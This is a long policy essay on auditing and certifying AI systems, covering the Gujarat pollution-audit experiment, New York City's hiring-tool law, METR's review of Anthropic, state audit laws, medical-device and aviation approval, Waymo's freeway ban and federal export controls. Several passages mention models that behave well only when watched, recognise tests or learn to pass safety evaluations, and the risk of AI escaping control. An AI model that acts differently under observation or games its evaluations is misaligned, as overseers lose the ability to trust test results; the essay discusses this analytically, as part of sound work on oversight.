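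Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to more honest firms taking part.

Plants also polluted less under the new system. When the researchers measured pollution at all the plants they could, about six months after the last audit, the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

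Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, an auditor would profit from a reputation for leniency even if somebody checked her work. There is some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the accuracy payments helped in the second year.

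The auditors in Gujarat also checked plants against numerical limits set by law, and a regulator could punish a plant that exceeded them. The certifiers of Responsible Care had looser standards to check, because its members chose their own targets.

A legislature could copy much of the Gujarat system for AI. Developers could pay into a fund, a public body could assign auditors from an approved list, and a second team could repeat some of the auditors' tests. This should work well for a hiring tool, because two teams can run the same applications through it and compare the results. It would be harder to apply to a judgement about whether a new model might one day deceive its developers, since two honest teams could easily disagree.

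Few people know how to audit the most advanced models, so random assignment could also send a developer an unqualified auditor. Many of those who do know how may hope to work for the companies they would audit. Two of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, the report on California's AI law by Singer and colleagues, have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI respectively.

### New York City's hiring law

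New York City tried compulsory audits early. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

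The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and of each combination of the two. For each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

In the pymetrics records, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.9. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking laws against discrimination.

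The city's rules bar auditors who helped build, sell or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But an employer or vendor can still choose and pay its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. The rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers, which could hide a problem at one of them, as the pymetrics totals hid the positions with much lower ratios.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers to check whether the employers complied. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

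The study could not show that the other 373 employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the tool's score must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a person's conclusion. An employer decides for itself whether its tool meets this test and does not have to tell anyone what it decided. An employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have one that recruiters treat as a minor factor, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is true.

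The city's enforcement agency did little to find out. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported that the agency had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The low number is not surprising, since few applicants know that software rejected them. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right agency.

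The agency had also examined 32 companies itself and found one that failed to comply. When the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations, just as the engineers in Gujarat had found much more by checking someone else's work.

The city could fix part of the problem cheaply by requiring every large employer to state publicly whether it uses a tool the law covers. An employer that used one without an audit would then have to admit it or lie, whereas now it can say nothing. The fines are also low, at $500 to $1,500 per violation, so a large employer might decide that an embarrassing audit would hurt it more than the fines.

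### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine its research in 2026, though no law required it to. The results show what voluntary access can reveal and omit.

METR was investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters to outsiders because a company whose models help to build their successors may advance faster than anyone can check its safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for this risk, which Anthropic wrote itself. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy's recent changes.

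In the public version of that report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

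A reader of the public version could reasonably have believed that Anthropic was comfortably below its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with the company that its models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Early that month, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met that threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Anthropic may have been about to say this even without METR's review.

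METR published a second document the same day, in which most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

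The public cannot check much of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the missing parts include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Readers who want to know whether the acceleration will continue would probably want that analysis most.

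METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and to say whether a conclusion depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This prevents a company from removing unfavourable findings without readers knowing. But METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

An earlier arrangement gave Anthropic more control, including the power to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic removed nothing, and the three METR researchers did not change any conclusions. A veto is still a serious weakness, because if a company used one, the public might never learn that the review existed.

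Since October 2026, Anthropic has been giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. These terms are better than those the auditors in Gujarat had under the old system. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, though not for money. Anthropic could refuse individual requests during METR's investigation, and no law would stop it from ending the arrangement if METR became too critical. METR also worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

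### New laws in California, Illinois and New York

Some states have begun to create a legal basis for AI audits. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two such laws on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

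Neither law requires AI developers to hire an auditor, so audits remain voluntary unless a contract or another law requires them. AB 1405 does, however, forbid anyone who is not on the register to offer or carry out an AI audit. According to Transparency Coalition, SB 813 requires a state agency to bring together working groups to develop standards and procedures for the verification organisations. The standards and procedures will depend heavily on who sits in those groups.

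A register should keep out some frauds and make it easier to punish a dishonest auditor. It won't be enough by itself, because the auditors in Gujarat also had licences. California could learn from the experiment by having somebody recheck a sample of registered auditors' work.

Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, which requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year. The Act also sets rules for what auditors can see, how long developers must keep the results and what they must publish. Developers covered by the Act cannot end the audits because they dislike the findings, whereas Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR.

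New York chose a weaker provision. Its amended RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, requires developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess risks, but it does not require an annual audit. A developer that uses no outsiders may have to admit this, which puts mild pressure on it to use them. Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license AI auditors, and its legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

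However, these laws mostly concern the most advanced models. If five employers rejected a job applicant because they used the same tool, she wouldn't learn that from an Illinois audit of a developer's plans for avoiding catastrophes.

### What do audits cost, and what do they prove?

The simplest objection to outside audits is their cost. METR's investigation took about half a year of one person's work, which a company the size of Anthropic could easily afford but a startup selling a triage tool to three hospitals would struggle to pay for. NTIA recommended requiring audits only for high-risk systems, and thought their scope should depend partly on available resources.

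For dangerous systems, audits may be very cheap compared with the harm they prevent. The grid company's backup control system, for example, brings society a net gain of $30 million a year. A yearly audit costing $100,000 would pay for itself if it made the company a third of a percentage point more likely to keep the backup. An audit of a program that sorts holiday photos offers no such gain. Small customers could also share the cost through their vendor, although an audit of the vendor's product may miss a problem that appears at only one hospital.

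Companies also worry about trade secrets, with some reason. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If he is right, full publication could increase the risk that METR was investigating.

This is a good argument against publishing everything at once, but not against letting an auditor or regulator see it. A company might also have to release the missing evidence after a year or two, when competitors would learn less from it. Preferably, someone outside the company should decide what counts as a secret, because the details that would help a rival may also embarrass the company. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

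The objection that methods are immature is harder to answer. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that a model may do well on a safety test merely because it has learned to do well on that test. Companies also do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may therefore be premature.

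In one estimate, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the same data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If a law had fined Anthropic for exceeding twice the earlier rate, each side could have chosen the analysis that suited it.

Better standards would help, and some researchers are trying to write them. Kim and colleagues prefer the word "assurance", borrowed from accounting, for outside reviews that continue throughout a system's life and examine how people built it as well as what it does. Their method includes interview questions for everyone from executives to the people the system affects, and a table for rating the work at each stage. They tried it on a tool that tags business documents and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and asked six experts for their opinions. The method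 found specific problems with both systems, but the researchers did not test whether systems with better ratings do less harm, which would take much longer to establish.

Cotra's objection applies much more strongly to a verdict that a system is safe than to a check of particular facts. METR did not need a mature science of AI risk to notice that a missing survey answer did not mean "no", or that the private report was worded less confidently than the public one. This kind of audit may even help the science mature, if the auditor publishes enough evidence for others to use.

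A bad audit can still be worse than none if people trust it. Critics call it "audit-washing" when a company uses a weak audit to make its system look better than it is. Visitors to websites with a TRUSTe privacy seal, for example, could not know that TRUSTe had allegedly skipped many of its checks. A hospital might cancel its own monitoring of a triage tool after hearing that the tool passed an audit, even though the auditor tested an older version on another hospital's patients. The auditor can reduce this danger by stating on the first page of her report which version she tested, who paid her, and that she did not judge whether missing 9% of a group of patients is acceptable.

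## Certification before deployment in high-risk settings

After an audit, the hospital can keep using its triage tool whatever the auditor finds. The last measure that Barrett and colleagues suggested to NIST, certification before deployment, would require the tool to be certified before the hospital could use it.

A certificate is an authorised body's formal finding that a system meets set requirements. A hospital can still use uncertified tools in its emergency department unless a law or contract forbids it. A licence is a government's permission to do something otherwise forbidden, such as running a nuclear reactor. Conformity assessment, a term common in European law, is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements. The maker can sometimes carry it out alone, so it doesn't always involve an independent check.

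Buyers should also check what a certificate covers. Dhiman explains that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI and usually lasts three years, with yearly checks. A vendor could hold one and still sell a triage tool that performs badly.

### Model, product or use

Suppose the vendor built its triage tool on a general-purpose language model that other companies use to plan holidays and write software. A certifier could examine the model, the tool, or the tool as this hospital uses it.

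Examining the model is efficient because thousands of products may depend on it. It is also the best way to look for dangers that are present wherever the model is used, such as an ability to help people make weapons. But the certifier has to test the triage tool itself to learn how many patients it misses. Only an examination of the hospital will show that it treats unusually many people who need an interpreter, or that night staff never question the tool's scores.

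*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) argues for approving each deployment of an AI system. The proposal describes a deployment by its model, data, permitted actions, human supervision, technical controls and purpose. An assessor then scores it out of 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records. The deployment passes only if every score reaches a threshold set for that field and country, so a high risk score must mean low risk. A tool with four scores of 95 and a 40 for human control would fail, although its average is 84. The certificate can include conditions, has an expiry date, and can be revoked after a serious incident.

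Separate thresholds make sense because high accuracy doesn't make up for being unable to switch a system off. The scores are harder to defend, because nobody has a good way to put discrimination and lost jobs on one 100-point scale. A regulator who tried would probably hide a political choice inside a number, as Kaminski warned. Deciding separately for each of a thousand hospitals would also be slow. It might be more practical to certify the tool once for stated conditions and make each hospital confirm that it meets them.

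### When the test results are inconclusive

In the hospital's trial, the tool missed 40 of 800 dangerously ill patients, or 5%. With a trial of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 3.7% to 6.7%. If the law sets a limit of 6%, the trial can't show whether the tool meets it. The hospital may then use the tool if a regulator has to prove that it breaks the limit, but can't use it until somebody runs a larger trial if the vendor has to prove that it meets the limit.

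The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence, as is usually the case with a new technology. Wasil and colleagues want regulators to set limits on AI risks and developers to show that they are within those limits. Under this approach, which they call affirmative safety, a lack of evidence of danger isn't enough.

Besides their limit for biological weapons, they suggest limits of 1 in 100,000 for AI escaping human control, 1 in 10,000 for a widespread increase in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society hasn't prepared for. These numbers are illustrative and have no time period. A law would need one, because a chance of 1 in 1,000 each year comes to about 1 in 100 over a decade.

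Developers could support their case with a model's behaviour in tests, evidence about its internal workings, or a design with mathematical guarantees. Wasil and colleagues explain that behaviour may not be enough, because two models could give identical answers in a test even if one follows instructions and the other does so only when it detects that somebody is watching. The developer would have to examine their internals to tell them apart. The regulator would also look at the company itself, including its protection against theft, its safety culture and its plans for shutting a model down in an emergency.

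However, Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen such a case. Two years later, Cotra complained that the field still lacks settled methods, which suggests that the problem remains. Until that changes, regulators might approve nothing or accept almost any number, depending on how strict they are.

A supporter can reply that if nobody can show a system is safe, nobody should release it. This is reasonable when the possible harm is a pandemic, but much less so for a tool that sorts job applications, where society can find mistakes and correct at least some of them.

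### Medical devices and planned updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, so advance approval is already routine in one high-risk field. The FDA asks for more evidence as the risk rises. It exempts most of the simplest devices from review but usually requires clinical evidence that the riskiest are safe and effective.

For moderate-risk medical devices, most makers only have to show the FDA that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This saves time, but a new device can pass by matching an old one that nobody tested well. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that this clearance is not a finding that a device is safe and effective. A 2016 law also exempts from FDA review some software that advises doctors, provided the doctors can independently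 check the basis for its advice.

Certifiers have to decide which product updates need a new review. If every change needs one, a vendor may leave a known fault in place to avoid the paperwork, but without any further review the certificate soon stops matching the product. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA clear authority to approve a plan for later changes together with a medical device. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without another review.

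The triage vendor, for instance, might plan to retrain its tool every year on recent patients. It could commit in its plan to release a new version only if the tool misses no more than 5% of dangerously ill patients overall and no more than 6% of those who need an interpreter. If the vendor wanted the tool to read X-rays as well, it would need a new review, because the agreed plan would not cover that change.

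This is one of the best ideas in the medical system for AI, but it depends on the maker knowing roughly how its product will change. The developer of a general-purpose model often discovers a new ability only after training. A plan for changes to the tool also does not cover changes in its surroundings, such as a new disease or cuts to a hospital's nursing staff.

### How Boeing helped to approve the 737 MAX

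The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design, the company's production system and each finished aircraft. It doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do part of the work on its behalf. Flying became very safe under this arrangement, but the arrangement also helped a dangerous design get certified.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed it back down by moving part of the tail. The software relied on a single sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. In Boeing's early design it could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees, but Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees.

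Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction, so it rated the malfunction as less than catastrophic. That rating let Boeing use only one sensor. Boeing employees did much of the checking for the FAA, and key FAA officials didn't know how powerful the software had become. A congressional investigation later cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did such work, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

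The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as a variant of a design it had first approved in 1967. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered the plane's flight-control software on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. In March 2019, the same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing another 157 people. The FAA did not ground the MAX until after this second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

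Boeing had to show the FAA that the 737 MAX was safe before the agency would approve it, but after the first crash the FAA acted as if someone had to prove the aircraft was too dangerous to fly. An AI certifier needs a rule for who bears the burden of proof after an accident involving an approved system, and it should set that rule before anyone stands to lose from the system's withdrawal.

Delegation will be hard to avoid in AI, since the people who best understand a new model usually work for its developer. In 2020, Congress kept delegation for aircraft but barred the FAA from delegating certain decisions about critical systems until the agency had checked the assumptions about how pilots would react. An AI regulator could likewise let a company run the tests but decide for itself whether a failure would be catastrophic.

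### Who may assess their own system in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, or if its use is listed in Annex III. The listed uses include hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, border control, and the safety of electricity and water supplies.

Providers assess nearly all Annex III systems themselves. They check their documents and quality management against the Act, sign a declaration and put the product on the market. The main exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition, where providers need an outside examiner unless they have fully applied the official technical standards.

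A company whose hiring tool rejects the same people everywhere would therefore certify itself, as would the grid company whose software could cause a $10 billion blackout. The triage tool is also on the list, but if it counts as a medical device, medical device rules would usually require an outside body to assess it.

Self-assessment under the Act is still stricter than using the AI RMF. The requirements are compulsory, a national authority can demand the records and order a product off the market, and fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But no outsider has to approve the system before people start using it. A substantial change requires a new assessment unless the provider planned for the change in the original assessment, much as in the American system for medical devices.

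Having an outside examiner does not guarantee safety either. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while it held a quality-system certificate from the German body TÜV Rheinland. Such bodies in Europe are often private firms that the manufacturer chooses and pays, so they have the same conflict of interest as the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

Most of these rules don't apply yet. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and negotiators agreed on them in May 2026. According to Dhiman, the duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. So there is no record yet of how well self-assessment works under the Act. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but they don't need a certificate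 before release.

### 275 million miles without a death

Even an honest and competent certifier runs into a limit that comes from arithmetic. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the certifier needs enough trials for that chance to fall to 5%:

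(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 300 trials without a failure, the certifier can be 95% confident that the system fails less than 1% of the time. After 3,000, the bound is 0.1%.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause fewer, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

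A successful company can eventually cover that distance. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. But Waymo covered most of those miles after regulators had let it carry the public, and it kept changing its software during that time. Strictly speaking, the count starts again with each version. Miles driven on old software are some evidence about new software if the changes are small, but certifiers have no formula for how much.

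Certifiers can also learn from more common events. Injuries happen far more often than deaths, so a company can show much sooner that its cars injure fewer people. Aircraft engineers also rely on calculation. They design for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which would take three billion hours of flying to demonstrate. So they test the parts and calculate how often several would fail together. These calculations can be wrong if their assumptions are wrong, as happened with the MAX.

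A certifier would need 300,000 trials without a disaster to show that a system meets Wasil and colleagues' limit of 1 in 100,000. Nobody can run that test if each trial is a year of public use. Putting 300,000 random questions to a chatbot takes only an afternoon, but passing that test is much weaker evidence of safety, because the model might still give a dangerous answer to one in every 100,000 questions. At 100 million questions a day, that would be 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

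Real users don't ask random questions, either. A criminal who wants help with a weapon will rephrase the request until something works, so the average failure rate is a poor measure of the danger. A certifier also can't list in advance everything that millions of people will do with a general-purpose model, as it could list the patients who might come to an emergency department. Wasil and colleagues add that models can sometimes recognise a test, and if they do, passing a thousand tests may be little better evidence of safety than passing one.

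Slow harms to society are even less suited to certification, because a certifier can't run 300 independent trials of a country's trust in its elections. A certifier who examines a single hiring tool would also miss the harm that comes from many employers using it. Certification could even add to that harm, because if only two vendors can afford a certificate, more employers will end up with the same tool.

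Certification before deployment works best for frequent failures in a well-defined use. For rare disasters, a certifier can check whether sensible safeguards exist, limit the first release and allow wider release as experience accumulates. This requires a permit whose limits officials can tighten again.

### Waymo loses the freeway

Waymo needs permission from two California agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and under what conditions its cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission approves its plans for protecting passengers. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new type of vehicle, which the DMV had approved. Waymo had applied in January.

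On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from driving without a human on any California freeway. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV called these trips an "imminent hazard". Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

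The DMV added a restriction to Waymo's permit rather than revoking it, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo may still carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel. It also chose to suspend freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no power. To get back on California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

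In contrast to the MAX case, the DMV acted within a week, before anyone was hurt, and made Waymo prove that the problem was gone. It may have learned from giving the company the benefit of the doubt earlier in the year. Waymo had paused its freeway rides in May after similar incidents, reported more than a dozen of them in a recall in June, and later resumed the rides.

The restriction also means that some people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will now drive themselves. Potter notes that Waymo claims 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. If that figure holds for freeways, a long ban could lead to more injuries than it prevents. But construction workers don't choose to take the risk these cars pose to them, and an average over all roads is weak evidence about one repeated mistake. Barring the cars only from the roads where they make that mistake seems a fair way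 to address both concerns.

### Early access and export controls in Washington

The federal government also began to restrict AI systems in 2026, but in a much less orderly way. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

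Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, to two models that Anthropic had already released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

The government worried that people could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5's hacking abilities, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. On 30 June, the company announced in a notice quoted by Willison (2026) that the department had lifted the controls.

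OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but at the government's request it first released the model only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. By early August, the government had reportedly finished its voluntary framework, but it declined to publish the document.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Its argument is roughly that a company which has watched the government remove a competitor's model will treat a request as an order. The Center is a liberal think tank critical of the administration, but people with other politics agreed. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme a de facto involuntary preapproval regime.

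A White House official, however, denied that the White House approves companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The same report, originally by CNBC, cited two people who said the administration was choosing who got early access. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate, such as its government contracts. So it is hard to prove that the framework is compulsory, but a cautious executive would probably treat it that way.

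Washington has no public standard for developers to meet, and that matters more than what people call the system. The California DMV, by contrast, named the incidents that worried it and told Waymo what it had to show. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly give only one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back one company's model while its rival's went on sale. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a military contract, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a decision is based on safety or a grudge.

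Some secrecy is justified, because a published list of hacking tests could help attackers. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rule, based on computing power or ability, so developers know whether their model will be reviewed. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure and court review. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute.

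Others would keep testing voluntary. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department test models before release since 2024. It fears that if approval were compulsory, officials could withhold it to extract political concessions. That fear looks reasonable after the events of June, but officials used their power then without any approval law, so refusing to pass one doesn't remove the danger. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) observes that voluntary testing also leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part.

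The federal measures are also narrow, since they concern hacking and national security rather than harms such as discrimination.

### Delay, capture and the advantage of being big

Waiting for approval can hurt people. In the hospital's trial, the tool caught eight more dangerously ill patients a year than the nurses did. If 100 hospitals want such a tool and a review takes a year, the delay means 800 missed patients. Suppose that one tool in five is bad and misses eight more patients a year than the nurses. If hospitals would notice within a year, the review prevents an average of 160 misses and causes 640, so it does more harm than good. If a bad tool would stay in use for five years before anyone noticed, the review prevents 800 misses, which is more than it causes.

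Advance approval makes most sense where users are slow to discover a failure or can't undo it. Regulators may still be too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a bad tool but rarely for delaying a good one. Deadlines, exemptions for low-risk products and limited early releases all help limit the resulting delays.

Some critics worry about delay because of competition with China. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, warned that restrictions on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals. War on the Rocks also warns that customers could switch to Chinese models, but attributes this risk to unpredictable pauses, and concludes that the United States needs the kind of formal body that the June order was written to avoid. A 60-day review with published criteria would let companies plan ahead, which they can't do when a directive arrives on a Friday night.

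Approval also favours large companies because much of its cost is fixed. If a review costs $2 million, a vendor with 1,000 hospitals pays $2,000 per hospital, while a startup with ten pays $200,000. Lower fees for small firms and shared test data would help. A certificate can also help a newcomer by giving hospitals that don't know the company some reason to trust its product. But because strict licensing favours established companies, one that lobbies for it may care more about limiting competition than about safety.

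Capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it supervises, or the politicians above it, instead of the public. The FAA's trust in Boeing shows the risk from industry, and the dispute over Anthropic's models shows why people worry about politicians. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal make both kinds of capture harder, though not impossible. Capture is a weaker argument for keeping everything voluntary, because the company then makes the decision itself. But a certificate from a captured certifier, like a bad audit, may lead people to stop checking for themselves.
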